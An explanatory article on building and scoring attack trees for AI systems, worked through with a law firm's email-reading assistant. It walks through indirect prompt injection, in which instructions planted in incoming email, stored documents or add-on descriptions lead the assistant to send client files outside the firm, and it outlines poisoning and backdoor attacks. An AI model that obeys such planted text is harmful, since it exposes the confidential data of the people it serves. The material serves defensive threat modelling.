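# Attack trees for assessing the security of AI systems: building them, scoring them and matching attackers to attacks

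## What an attack tree is, and what can be attacked in an AI system

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal down into the steps that would achieve it. The goal is at the top, and below it the diagram branches into alternative methods and necessary steps until each branch ends in an action simple enough to assess on its own. Security analysts use these trees to compare the ways into a system and decide where to put defences. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, 2013) surveys more than 30 methods of this kind and describes their use on industrial control systems, voting systems and communication between vehicles. Attack trees can also be drawn for AI systems, which share the weaknesses of the ordinary computers they run on. AI systems have further weaknesses because they learn from data and, in the case of chatbots, take instructions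 in plain language.

### A small example

Shostack (2014), in *Attack Trees*, a chapter of a textbook on threat modelling, gives a tree for getting into a building. Every branch in it is an alternative: a door, a window, a wall and so on. One entry, photographing a key and reproducing it, is really two actions. Splitting that entry, putting an alarm on the door and dropping most of the other methods leaves a tree with five leaves:

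- Get into the office (OR)
  - Break a window that the alarm does not cover
  - Go in by the door (AND)
    - Learn the alarm code
    - Have a working key (OR)
      - Borrow a key from an employee
      - Copy a key (SAND)
        - Photograph the key
        - Cut a copy from the photograph

The root is the attacker's goal, which here is getting into the office. The five entries with nothing beneath them are the leaves, the steps that the analyst has chosen not to break down further. An OR node requires only one of its children, so the burglar can use either a borrowed key or a copied one. An AND node requires all of its children in any order, so the burglar must have both the code and a key at the door but can get either one first. A SAND node (short for sequential AND) requires all of its children in a set order, such as photographing a key and then cutting a copy from the photograph.

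An attack path is a set of leaves that together achieve the root, with every leaf needed. This tree has three: break the window; learn the code and borrow a key; learn the code, photograph a key and cut the copy. A burglar can also get in by learning the code and then breaking the window, but that is not an attack path because the code is unnecessary. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) makes the same distinction with a tree for stealing a PIN. Taking the victim's notebook is enough, and so is intercepting transactions that rely on weak encryption, so doing both is not an attack path.

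Whether a set of leaves reaches the root is a matter of Boolean logic. With W for the window, C for the code, B for borrowing, P for the photograph and K for cutting the copy, the office tree comes to

root = W or (C and (B or (P and K))).

Analysts call this the structure function. It treats SAND as a plain AND, because true and false values don't record order. The order matters when calculating how long an attack takes or finding the step at which a guard could interrupt it.

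Even a tree this small is of some use to the owner. Two of the three paths include the alarm code, so changing it every week makes both harder, while a better lock on the key cabinet does nothing to secure the window. If the same code also opened a back entrance, its node would have two parents. Analysts would still call the drawing a tree, but mathematically it would be a directed acyclic graph, the "DAG" in the title of the survey by Kordy and colleagues.

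### Where the method came from

Attack trees grew out of fault trees, which engineers have used since the early 1960s to show how component failures bring down a whole system. *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* (2023) places the introduction of fault trees at Bell Labs. Weiss applied the idea to security under the name "threat logic trees" in a paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)'s *Proceedings of the 14th National Computer Security Conference* (1991). His example broke down the goal of gaining administrator privileges on a UNIX machine. Amoroso described very similar "threat trees" in a 1994 textbook.

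The method may well be older than these publications. Amenaza Technologies' *Attack Tree Origins* reports that Amoroso first met it on a project with colleagues from the defence and intelligence communities. The company sells attack-tree software, and its account relies partly on private conversations that outsiders cannot check. *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (Salter, Saydjari and colleagues, 1998) gives the account some support. The paper came out of a working group sponsored by the US National Security Agency, and two of its four authors, Salter and Wallner, worked at the agency. It describes adversaries by their resources, access and tolerance of risk, and compares those traits with what an attacker would need to exploit each weakness.

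Kordy and colleagues credit that paper with the first use of the name "attack tree". Its fourth author, Schneier, was probably using it earlier, because the name appears throughout *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures* (Schneier, 1998), a patent he applied for in December 1996.

Schneier's magazine article *Attack Trees* (1999) made the method popular. It first covered the ways to open a safe: pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly. After Schneier marked each leaf possible or impossible, two attacks remained possible: cutting the safe open and bribing its owner for the combination. He then drew a tree for reading e-mail encrypted with the program PGP. Most of the cheap attacks in that tree bypassed the encryption, such as recording the keystrokes, photographing the screen or guessing the passphrase,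 although users worried about the length of their encryption keys. Schneier invented the values in the safe tree for illustration, and his ranking of the PGP attacks rests on his own judgement as a cryptographer.

These early trees had only AND and OR nodes. *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects* (2022) cites later work by Jhawar and colleagues for trees with sequential AND nodes.

### Components fail, attackers choose

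Attack trees took almost all their machinery from fault trees, including the unwanted event at the top, the AND and OR gates, and the practice of breaking events down until further detail is no longer useful. An attack path corresponds to what reliability engineers call a minimal cut set in a fault tree. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) shows how close the two kinds of tree are with the example of a locked door. Its fault tree has a branch in which a person is trapped because there is a fire and the door is locked, but the same lock also keeps burglars out.

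The events at the bottom of an attack tree are deliberate actions, whereas those in a fault tree can happen by chance. This changes the meaning of an OR node, because a burglar can choose how to get in. Suppose two independent routes lead to the root, with success chances of 30% and 20%. In a fault tree, either event may happen on its own, so the chance of the top event is the sum less the overlap, or 44% (30 + 20 − 6). In an attack tree, as Kolb and colleagues explain, the node usually takes the value of the better route, 30%, because the attacker picks it. That convention assumes the attacker can tell which route is better and tries only one. A burglar who tries the door after failing at the window has a greater than 30% chance of getting in.

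Because attackers choose what to attack and how, past frequencies are also a poor guide to future attacks. Bars on a window send burglars to the door, whereas replacing a valve in a plant does not make a pump elsewhere fail more often. Ingoldsby (2021) adds, in *Attack Tree-based Threat Risk Analysis*, that an adversary may pick a method because nobody has seen it before, in which case there are no statistics on it. He imagines two technically identical systems, one holding the plans of an advanced weapon and the other a good pizza recipe. Average figures for that type of system would fit neither. Ingoldsby is the founder of Amenaza and has a product to sell, but his argument does not depend on the product. Without frequencies, the analyst has to rely on judgement.

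### The parts of an AI system that an attacker can reach

A system built around a language model has more parts to attack than the burglar's door and window, though not every system has all of these parts.

| Part | What it is | An attack that starts there |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The examples from which the model learns, much of it from the internet | Add or alter examples before training |
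| Model file | The numbers that training produced, with the code that runs them | Hide unwanted behaviour in a model that others will download |
| Prompts and retrieved text | The user's request, the developer's standing instructions, and documents that the system fetches | Write an instruction into a document that the system will fetch |
| Memory | Notes that the system keeps from one session and reads in later ones | Get a false note saved |
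| Tools | Functions that the model can call, such as a web browser or a command line | Cause the model to run a command that its user never asked for |
| Ordinary software | Servers, accounts, libraries and networks around the model | Steal an administrator's password |

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), compiled for NIST, provides a standard vocabulary for attacks specific to machine learning. It leaves attacks on the surrounding platform to conventional cybersecurity taxonomies. An analyst who took every leaf from its list would therefore miss the attacks in the last row of the table, including the kind of route that Schneier found cheapest against PGP.

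In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a finished model so that the model gives the wrong answer, often in a way that a person wouldn't notice. A familiar example is a stop sign altered so that an image classifier takes it for a speed-limit sign. In a poisoning attack, which happens earlier, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples or tampers with the model's parameters. In model extraction, the attacker tries to obtain information about the model, such as its architecture or weights. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. This can do harm even if the record's contents stay hidden, since being in a clinic's data set may be enough to identify someone as a patient.

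Prompt injection is specific to systems built on language models, which receive their instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types an instruction meant to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the instruction in a web page, email or file that the system reads while working for someone else. Vassilev and colleagues classify both under loss of availability, integrity and privacy, so the same leaf can appear under several roots in a set of attack trees.

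Some of these attacks are themselves small trees. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker teaches the model to react to a hidden pattern and later shows it an input that contains the pattern. Vassilev and colleagues note that this requires control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use, so the attack is a SAND node in which the attacker first plants the backdoor and then presents the pattern. They also note that an attacker who controls the source code can plant the backdoor there, which makes the planting step an OR node.

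Schneier's safe was easier to analyse in one respect, because he could mark a leaf "impossible". According to Vassilev and colleagues, widely used machine-learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, and people adopt most defences because they appear to work. An analyst can still rule out a poisoning leaf if the attacker has no way to reach the training data. But an evasion leaf, for a model that anyone may query, should rarely be rated harder than "difficult".

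### Checklists, and the questions they leave open

Analysts usually draw on existing resources when they build an attack tree. Three of these, STRIDE, MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications, can suggest leaves for the tree, and a fourth, CVSS, can suggest a score for a leaf. STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created in 1999 according to *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling*, is a checklist of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue, from the US non-profit MITRE, of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications, from a non-profit foundation for software security, lists the risks that its contributors consider most serious in software built on large language models. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability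 Scoring System, rates the severity of a software weakness from 0 to 10. Its exploitability component covers how easy the weakness is to use, separately from the harm done.

To assess a system's security, an analyst must work out which routes to the goal exist, how hard each one is, and who could take it. The tree's structure shows only which routes exist. Estimating their difficulty requires scores on the leaves and rules for combining them. Identifying who could take them requires a description of each threat source, meaning whoever or whatever could cause the harm, such as a criminal group, an insider or an accident.

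Ingoldsby divides the conditions for an attack slightly differently. He says the system must have a weakness, and the attacker must have the resources to exploit it and expect to gain from doing so. This makes motive a separate condition, which is easy to overlook if "who could take it" covers only skill and money. Schneier considers both means and motive when he writes that bored graduate students may study a system closely but will not usually resort to bribery, whereas organised criminals will pay for expensive attacks and risk prison.

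Breaking the office window takes no skill, but it makes a noise, so a burglar who wants to come back next month will avoid it. Borrowing a key is easy for a colleague of the person who holds it and nearly impossible for a stranger. The difficulty of attacking an AI system also depends on the attacker. An employee who maintains the training data can poison it without breaking into anything. An outsider may have no access to that data but still be able to publish a web page that the finished system will one day read.

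## How a tree is built for an AI system

Suppose a law firm is about to give its lawyers an AI assistant that reads their email, sends email for them and opens client files. The firm wants to know how those files could end up with an outsider.

Shostack (2014), in *Threat Modeling*, builds a tree in six steps: choose a way of drawing it, create the root, add nodes below, consider whether anything is missing, mark the nodes that need no further analysis, and check that people can read the result. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, first draw the system and list the threats to each component, then connect those threats into trees. Their order suits an AI assistant better because it can be attacked in many ways, and the analyst can check the finished tree against the list.

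### Drawing the system and listing threats

Analysts usually draw a data flow diagram, which shows the components, the data stores and what passes between them. They add trust boundaries, which are lines between zones with different privileges. Nagaraja and Bahsi drew eight zones for a medical AI assistant, including separate zones for the user, the language model, the software that coordinates it and the outside services it calls. They treated everything that crosses a boundary as a possible attack route.

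At the law firm, the main crossings are these:

| What crosses | From | To | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | Anyone on the internet | The assistant, through the mailbox | The message contains instructions for the assistant |
| A login | Someone claiming to be a lawyer | The mailbox and client files | The password is stolen |
| An add-on | An outside publisher | The assistant | The add-on copies the files that the assistant opens |
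| Prompts and extracts from files | The firm | The company that runs the model | An intruder at that company reads them |
| Outgoing email | The assistant | Anyone on the internet | A client file goes to the wrong address |

STRIDE lists six types of threat to consider at each point where data crosses a trust boundary. For incoming email, spoofing could be a forged sender, and elevation of privilege could be a stranger using the text of an email to open files through the assistant's permissions. MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP list then add attacks that STRIDE's broad categories may not bring to mind.

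The drawing of the system can be incomplete. *SAFE-AI*, a security framework from MITRE (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), divides an AI system into four elements: the environment (networks, computers and storage), the platform (operating system and application software), the model, and the data used to train and tune it. A law firm that drew only its mailboxes and files would have left out the model and the data used to train and tune it.

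### Choosing the root

The root of the tree should be a harm to the firm, such as client files reaching an outsider, rather than a technique such as prompt injection. A tree with prompt injection at the root would leave out other routes to that harm, such as stolen passwords, and would include many injections that do the firm no harm.

The attacker may describe the same event differently. In Ingoldsby's example, a mugger injures someone during a robbery. The mugger's goal is money, but the victim might put the injury at the root. Similarly, someone who wants the law firm's files may be trying to win a lawsuit or blackmail a client. The firm can do little about those ambitions, so it puts the point where it suffers the harm at the root of its tree.

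A root can also be too low. Ingoldsby recalls that hijackers diverted over 30 aircraft in 1969 alone, often to Cuba, and that the aviation industry told pilots to comply. This worked well against hijackers whose goal was to reach Cuba, but the industry's defences failed against the attackers of September 2001, for whom hijacking was a step towards a much higher goal. Ingoldsby advises placing the root one level above what management asked for, because in his experience managers dismiss an analysis that goes two levels higher. At the law firm, one level up might be "an outsider learns a client's secrets", which would include overheard telephone calls. The example here keeps the lower root. Other harms, such as the assistant sending a client false advice, would need their own roots.

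### Working downward

Shostack suggests some ways to divide the first level below the root, such as by people, process and technology, or by the stages of a product's life from design to disposal. Ingoldsby finds trees easier to understand and extend when their upper levels follow the system's architecture. When he was drawing a tree for burgling a house, a contact in the US special forces told him that the only ways into a building are the roof, the walls and the floor.

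Three of the crossings at the law firm give three branches:

- Client files reach an outsider (OR)
  - A. Indirect prompt injection (AND)
    - a1. Get text with instructions into the mailbox
    - a2. The assistant obeys the text
    - a3. The files leave by email
  - B. Stolen login (AND)
    - b1. Obtain a lawyer's password
    - b2. Defeat the second factor
  - C. Malicious add-on (AND)
    - c1. Publish the add-on
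    - c2. The firm installs it

The second factor is a further proof of identity, such as a code on the lawyer's phone. The structure function is

root = (a1 and a2 and a3) or (b1 and b2) or (c1 and c2).

The tree therefore has three attack paths, and blocking one leaf in each would close all of them. The steps of branch A can only happen in the order shown. A SAND node would represent this more exactly, but an AND node is enough for finding the paths.

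Shostack recommends trees with only OR nodes, which are easy to read and work well as checklists. But an OR-only version of this tree would not show that the firm needs to stop only one of the three steps in branch A, which is the most useful fact about that branch. Shostack is right that mixed trees can be ambiguous. He shows an outline of an attack on voting equipment in which a reader cannot tell whether the attacker must gather knowledge and gain inside access, or do only one of these. Writing the operator beside each parent, as above, mostly solves this.

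Ingoldsby suggests naming leaves with a verb and a noun, as in "pick lock", because leaves are things that the attacker does. Three leaves in the law-firm tree don't fit this pattern because they are things that others do: the assistant obeys, the assistant sends the files, and the firm installs the add-on. The attacker can only try to bring these about, which makes them harder to assess than picking a lock.

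### Separating preconditions from the attack

Listing threats by component produces entries like "an attacker injects a malicious prompt via an external knowledge base". Nagaraja and Bahsi break this entry into three parts. The precondition is that the system uses outside content without cleaning it. The execution is that an attacker hides an instruction in that content. The impact is that the assistant recommends a drug the patient should not take. They then saw that poisoning the knowledge base depends on the same precondition, so one fix would help against both attacks. In a companion paper, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), Nagaraja and Bahsi join the precondition and execution with a SAND node and attach the impact to the root.

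The line between preconditions and execution is not always clear. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment* treats the hidden instruction as a precondition in one passage and as part of the execution in another. Some of the paper's preconditions are facts about the system, and others are footholds that the attacker has to gain first. It helps to separate the two kinds, because the owner can often change a fact about the system by changing a setting.

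Branch A relies on two such facts: the assistant reads mail from strangers, and it may send mail to any address. Branch C relies on add-ons having the same access to client files as the assistant. None of these facts is a leaf, because the attacker doesn't have to make it true. But if the firm gave add-ons no access to files, branch C as drawn would no longer reach the root. The analyst should list these facts beside the tree and recheck them whenever the settings change.

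The same split helps the firm place defences. The firm could keep strangers' mail away from the assistant, which hinders a1, or use a filter that looks for hidden instructions, which hinders a2. It could also limit the files the assistant can open, which would reduce the harm if branch A succeeded. Nagaraja and Bahsi attach each defence to the step it hinders and treat that step as harder, but the step stays in the tree.

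Ingoldsby also describes defences that add a step for the attacker. If a lawyer had to approve every message to a new address, branch A would gain a fourth leaf, "get the lawyer's approval". The analyst would then ask how the approval might fail. For example, a busy lawyer might approve anything that looks routine.

### Deciding where to stop

Ingoldsby stops dividing a step when more detail would not help the tree's readers. "Break glass" need not be split into picking up a rock and throwing it, but intercepting the code of a garage-door opener takes several steps to describe. At the law firm, b1 could be split into showing a lawyer a fake login page, trying passwords leaked from another site, and infecting a laptop. One leaf is enough for a first comparison of the three branches, but a firm choosing between staff training and a password manager would need the methods listed separately.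 It would also find that some fake login pages pass on the second factor as the victim types it, so one attack can achieve both b1 and b2.

Adding detail to a tree increases the number of attack paths, especially under AND nodes. The number of paths through an OR node is the sum of the paths through its children, while for an AND node it is the product. If each leaf of branch A had three variants, the branch would have 27 paths. Ingoldsby calculates that an AND node with five children, each achievable in 15 ways, has 759,375 paths, and he knows of a tree for critical infrastructure with tens of billions of paths.

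Some of that growth is artificial. Ingoldsby imagines an attacker who must get through four similar Windows computers, each with 800 possible attacks. Treating the choices as independent gives about 410 billion combinations. But an attacker who found a method for the first computer would use it on the other three, so linking the four copies of the subtree reduces the number to 800.

### Looking for missing branches

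Shostack goes through the nodes one at a time and asks whether each could happen another way. For a3, the files might leave through a web address that the assistant requests, if it can browse. The analyst can also check the tree against the table of crossings. The law-firm tree has no branch for the company that runs the model, or for an email accidentally sent to the wrong address. Both are left out only to keep the example small, and a real analyst would add them or record why not. Shostack marks a node as impossible instead of deleting it, so later readers can see that somebody considered it.

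Neither check can show that a tree is complete, because there is no way to know how many children a node should have. Shostack gives the example of a safe whose designers never thought of someone pouring liquid nitrogen on the metal and hitting it with a hammer.

*Is my attack tree correct?* (2017) sets a stricter standard for analysts who have a formal model of the system, which describes its possible states and the moves between them. At minimum, a node must pass a test called Meet, which checks whether its children make sense in that system. A stronger test, Match, checks whether the children express exactly the node's goal. The root of the law-firm tree would fail Match, because client files can also reach an outsider through a stolen laptop. But the test would reveal this only if the model included the laptop. Few firms are likely to have such a model, and *On Validating Attack Trees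 with Attack Effects* notes that human review has been the only justification for how analysts break attacks down.

Shostack concludes that sorting threats into a tree may need one person or a very close-knit team, based on a single project that produced a large public set of trees about attacks on US elections. The project team collected threats from the literature, brainstorming and its own research, then tried to sort them into a tree in a facilitated group session. That failed, and individuals did the sorting instead.

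### Other places to start

The procedure so far lists threats by component and then works down from a goal. Either step can also be done alone. An analyst who starts only from goals ties every branch to a harm but will miss attackers whose aims nobody imagined, as the aviation industry did.

Applying STRIDE to each component is more systematic and needs less imagination, but according to Nagaraja and Bahsi, the resulting threats tend to be vague and unconnected to any final harm. For example, "tampering with the mailbox" doesn't show that a tampered message could cause a client file to be sent outside the organization. Attacks that combine weaknesses in several components are easy to miss for the same reason.

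Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, start from assets, the things worth protecting. The three researchers, who work at Intel, object that methods based on a catalogue of attacks require a team to examine the whole product again for each new attack. They want the team to examine it once and reuse the results. They name eight types of AI asset:

- inputs
- outputs
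- explanations of outputs
- data sets
- model parameters
- criteria for validation or monitoring
- results of validation or monitoring
- hyperparameters, which are settings such as the model's size and the pace of training

For each known weakness, the team records which assets an attacker could affect and how. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues define nine kinds of access: four of reading, four of writing, and the ability to withhold an asset from its users. One kind of writing, "contribute", means adding material without being able to read the rest. At the law firm, an outsider controls every word of an email but cannot see what the lawyer asked the assistant to do. The outsider therefore has only "contribute" access to the complete prompt, which is enough for a prompt injection.

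The team then compares its records with a library that lists the minimum access each attack requires. For a backdoor attack, it lists "contribute" for the training data and "make limited changes" for the inputs. If known weaknesses would give an attacker both, the attack is in scope. The result converts easily into a tree in which the attack is an AND node with its requirements as children, and each requirement is an OR node whose children are the weaknesses that would satisfy it.

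This method works better than the others for parts that the firm cannot inspect. Kressel and colleagues point out that most organisations get their models from elsewhere and have little or no way to determine the risks. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues have the team write down what it assumes about such a model and why, citing the producer's reputation or records of where the model came from. Others can then challenge those assumptions.

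An asset-centric analysis will miss any attack that is not in the library, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues were still building theirs. The comparison also checks each requirement separately, so a careless team could combine an employee's access to the training data with a stranger's access to the running system and report an attack that neither could carry out alone. Teams can avoid this by keeping separate records for each kind of adversary, as the researchers suggest. The researchers demonstrated the method on a system for searching company documents and on a programming assistant, but did not test whether it helps teams find more threats.

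The quickest way to start is with a tree that someone else has drawn. Shostack describes three uses of trees: working through an existing one to find threats, drawing one for a particular project, and drawing one for others to use. An analyst working through an existing tree asks at each node whether that problem, or a variant of it, affects the system. The law firm could use the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' fraud tree, which is based on real cases, to think about dishonest staff.

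A borrowed tree will lack whatever is new or specific to the system. For example, an older tree for attacks on email would have nothing like a2. A borrowed tree also omits whatever its author overlooked. Shostack finds that a published map of threats to SSL, a protocol for encrypting internet traffic, has a large branch for server configuration but no equivalent for the users' side. He considers it difficult even for experts to draw trees for general use.

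Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend combining their method with the catalogues it was meant to improve on. A firm with limited time could reasonably list threats by component, build the tree from the goal, and then use a library or a borrowed tree to look for gaps.

### What a language model changes

Most of the procedure would work for any software, but a2 is harder to assess because its outcome can vary. The office window in the burglary example either has an alarm or does not, whereas an assistant may obey a planted instruction one day and ignore the same words the next. Kressel and colleagues warn that AI systems often behave non-deterministically, and that assessors used to ordinary software may miss threats as a result.

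"The assistant obeys" is therefore a tendency, and the leaf should specify the model, standing instructions and number of attempts used to measure it. If an email works once in a hundred tries and the tries are independent, an attacker who sends a hundred emails has a 63% chance of at least one success. When the supplier replaces the model, the firm has to test a2 again, even though nothing about b1 or b2 has changed.

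The single stream of text that makes prompt injection possible also makes trust boundaries harder to draw. An analyst can draw one between the internet and the mailbox, but no reliable boundary inside the prompt separates the lawyer's request from a stranger's email. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues count earlier conversation, retrieved documents, tool descriptions and tool results among the parts of an input. Each can carry instructions, so a fuller tree would make a1 an OR node with a child for every source of text.

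An attack can come from data already inside a trust boundary, so it is risky to take the common shortcut of assuming, as Nagaraja and Bahsi do, that flows within the boundary are secure. At a law firm, for example, many of the stored documents came from the opposing side of a case. Such a document may have been inside the boundary for years before the assistant opens it and reads an instruction in it.

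It also connects branches that look separate. Each add-on has a description of what it does, written for the model, and the software joins this description to the lawyer's request. If the firm stopped add-ons from accessing client files, the malicious add-on in branch C could no longer copy them. But its description could still contain an instruction for the assistant to email them, so c2 would lead back into a2.

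### Trees and attack graphs

Drawing a tree by hand is slow, and people overlook things. The main alternative is an attack graph, which software usually generates. *A Survey of Automatic Generation of Attack Trees and Attack Graphs* defines one as a set of states and the moves between them, with some states marked as starting points and others as states where the intruder has succeeded. A graph can have several goals and contain loops, as when an attacker retries a failed action. Graphs also show the preconditions of each move, which trees generally leave implicit.

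MulVAL is a popular open-source generator. According to *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021), it takes in vulnerability databases, network scan results and the system's configuration. It turns these into facts and applies rules of the form "if these conditions hold, the attacker gains this". A rule for the law firm might be that anyone who can write to a mailbox the assistant reads can put text into the assistant's prompt. Each conclusion becomes a fact that other rules can use, until the program has traced "all the possible paths from the initial configuration to the goal privileges" (*Attack Graph Obfuscation*, 2019). The same paper describes MulVAL as efficient even with thousands of computers.

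An automatically generated attack graph includes only the attacks that its facts and rules describe. A scan can find an outdated mail server, but somebody has to write the rule for an assistant that follows strangers' instructions. *ATAG* (2025) uses MulVAL for applications built on AI agents, and notes that its rules can be extended to cover known attack techniques. Ingoldsby adds that large graphs become tangled and leave just as many routes to consider.

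The choice between an attack tree and an attack graph depends mostly on timing. Nagaraja and Bahsi point out that the detailed configuration data behind an attack graph is often unavailable until late in development or after deployment. The law firm has not yet installed its assistant, so there is nothing to scan. It can still draw the tree now and use it to decide whether the assistant should be able to send email at all. Generating the tree automatically does not entirely avoid the problem, because every method in the survey's 20 papers needs some description of the system. Once the assistant is running, a generated graph could replace the hand-drawn guesses about servers and accounts. The firm would still have to test the assistant to find out how often it obeys a planted instruction.

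## How a tree is scored

The law firm's tree shows three ways for client files to reach an outsider. To find out which one the firm should worry about most, an analyst gives each leaf a value, such as the amount of money the step costs the attacker, and combines the values node by node up to the root.

The analyst first needs an exact question. Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012), in *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees*, point out that asking for "the costs" is not enough. The analyst has to choose between the attacker's costs and the defender's, because that determines the numbers on the leaves. The analyst also has to choose between the lowest, highest and average cost, because that determines how to calculate the value of an OR node. The question "What is the least that an attacker has to spend?" specifies both choices.

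### When scores can be computed from the leaves up

Schneier explained the calculation through examples and gave no formal definition of what a tree means. Mantel and Probst (2019) note that other researchers criticised the resulting ambiguity. Mauw and Oostdijk (2006), in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, supplied a definition. In their account, a tree stands for the set of attacks it contains, which they call an attack suite. The law-firm tree stands for

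{ {a1, a2, a3}, {b1, b2}, {c1, c2} }.

The analyst can find this set by working upward from the leaves. Each leaf stands for one attack with one step. At an OR node, the analyst collects all the attacks of its children. At an AND node, the analyst forms every combination that takes one attack from each child, and joins the attacks in each combination into a single attack.

Trees with different shapes can stand for the same attacks. In the office tree, the door branch needs the alarm code and a key, with two ways to get the key. Another analyst might draw two separate branches, "code and borrowed key" and "code and copied key". Mauw and Oostdijk regard such differences as left over from the way the analyst worked, so both drawings should receive the same score. They show that this will happen if the rules for combining values meet three conditions:

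- The order of the children makes no difference.
- The grouping of the children makes no difference.
- The AND rule distributes over the OR rule.

With ⊕ for the OR rule and ⊗ for the AND rule, the third condition is

x ⊗ (y ⊕ z) = (x ⊗ y) ⊕ (x ⊗ z).

For the attacker's lowest cost, ⊕ takes the smaller of two numbers and ⊗ adds them. The condition then holds, because the code plus the cheaper key costs the same as the cheaper of "code plus borrowed key" and "code plus copied key". Mathematicians call a set of values with two such operations a semiring. When the conditions hold and no leaf appears in more than one place, the analyst can score the tree by visiting each node once, without listing the attack paths, which may number in the billions.

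Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, list many rules that meet the conditions. They include these:

| Score at the root | At an OR node | At an AND node |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | Take the smallest | Add |
| Lowest skill that is enough | Take the smallest | Take the largest |
| Shortest time, one step at a time | Take the smallest | Add |
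| Shortest time, steps in parallel | Take the smallest | Take the largest |
| Chance of success on the best path | Take the largest | Multiply |

The skill rule takes the largest value at an AND node because an attacker who can manage the hardest step can manage the rest.

Some sensible questions have rules that fail the conditions. One example, from Mauw and Oostdijk, is the cost of defending against every attack. The defender can stop one attack by blocking whichever step is cheapest to block, so an AND node takes the smallest of its children's values. To stop all the attacks, the defender has to pay to block each one, so an OR node adds its children's values.

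Suppose window bars for the office cost $100, changing the alarm code $40, locking up the keys $30, preventing photographs $50 and preventing copies $60. Working up the original tree gives 100 + min(40, 30 + min(50, 60)) = $140. Working from the list of three attack paths gives 100 + min(40, 30) + min(40, 50, 60) = $170. The lower figure is correct here, because changing the code blocks both routes through the door. The calculation from the list chooses a defence for each path separately, so it includes $30 for locking up the keys, which is unnecessary once the code is changed.

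### Scoring the law-firm tree

The figures below are invented to show the method. Skill runs from 1 (anyone could do the step) to 5 (few specialists could). Each chance of success is for a single attempt.

| Leaf | Cost | Skill | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1. Get text with instructions into the mailbox | $10 | 1 | 95% |
| a2. The assistant obeys the text | $500 | 3 | 30% |
| a3. The files leave by email | $0 | 2 | 50% |
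| b1. Obtain a lawyer's password | $200 | 2 | 30% |
| b2. Defeat the second factor | $2,000 | 2 | 40% |
| c1. Publish the add-on | $1,000 | 4 | 80% |
| c2. The firm installs it | $0 | 1 | 10% |

The $500 for a2 is the cost of writing and testing a text that the assistant is likely to obey. Each branch of this tree is an AND node whose children are all leaves, so the rules give one row per path:

| Path | Cost | Skill | Chance of success |
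|---|---|---|---|
| A. Indirect prompt injection | $510 | 3 | 14.25% |
| B. Stolen login | $2,200 | 2 | 12% |
| C. Malicious add-on | $1,000 | 4 | 8% |

For path A, the cost is 10 + 500 + 0 = $510, the skill is 3 (the largest of 1, 3 and 2), and the chance is 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 14.25%. At the root, the OR rules take the lowest cost, $510, the lowest skill, 2, and the highest chance, 14.25%.

Multiplying the chances within a path assumes that success at one step does not make another more likely. This may not hold for path B, since one fake login page can achieve both b1 and b2. If b2 worked 90% of the time once b1 had succeeded, path B would have a 27% chance of success, making it the most likely of the three to succeed. The analyst can avoid this error by scoring each step as if the earlier ones have succeeded.

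### Scores that belong to different attacks

The root's lowest cost is $510 and its lowest skill is 2, but these values come from different paths. The $510 attack is path A, which needs skill 3, and the attack that needs only skill 2 is path B, which costs $2,200. If the firm read the two values together, it might worry that an attacker with skill 2 and $510 could get the files, though on these figures that attacker cannot complete any of the three paths.

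The remedy is to keep every path that no other path dominates. One path dominates another if it is at least as good for the attacker on every score and better on at least one. Path A dominates path C because it is cheaper and needs less skill. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since A is cheaper and B needs less skill. The undominated paths, A and B, form the Pareto front.

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that an analyst can also compute this front from the leaves up. Each node holds a list of cost-and-skill pairs instead of a single number. At an OR node, the analyst merges the children's lists. At an AND node, the analyst forms every combination of one pair from each child, adding the costs and taking the largest skill. After either step, the analyst deletes the dominated pairs. This takes more work than keeping a single number, but every pair at the root belongs to an actual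 attack in the tree.

The firm still has to decide which of the few undominated paths matters most, and that depends on who is likely to attack it. A specialist hired by a rival would probably choose A, whereas someone with money but little technical skill would have to choose B.

### One path or all of them

The 14.25% at the root is the chance that an attacker succeeds by trying only the best path. If someone tries all three and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

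1 − (1 − 0.1425) × (1 − 0.12) × (1 − 0.08) = 30.6%.

This is more than double the first figure, so a report that gives only "the probability of a breach" is ambiguous. The higher figure could describe either a more capable attacker, who would need skill 4 and $3,710 for all three attempts, or three separate attackers who each try one path.

The 14.25% figure helps the firm predict what a single well-informed attacker will do. The 30.6% figure is closer to what the firm needs to estimate its overall exposure, but it assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently, which is often doubtful. For example, a firm whose staff click on fake login pages may also be careless about installing add-ons.

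Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues note that the total chance does not fit the general conditions, because it depends on which steps fail as well as which succeed. If the tree has no shared leaves, the analyst can still work upward, multiplying the chances at each AND node. At each OR node, the analyst adds the chances and subtracts the overlap, as in a fault tree.

### Adding a defence

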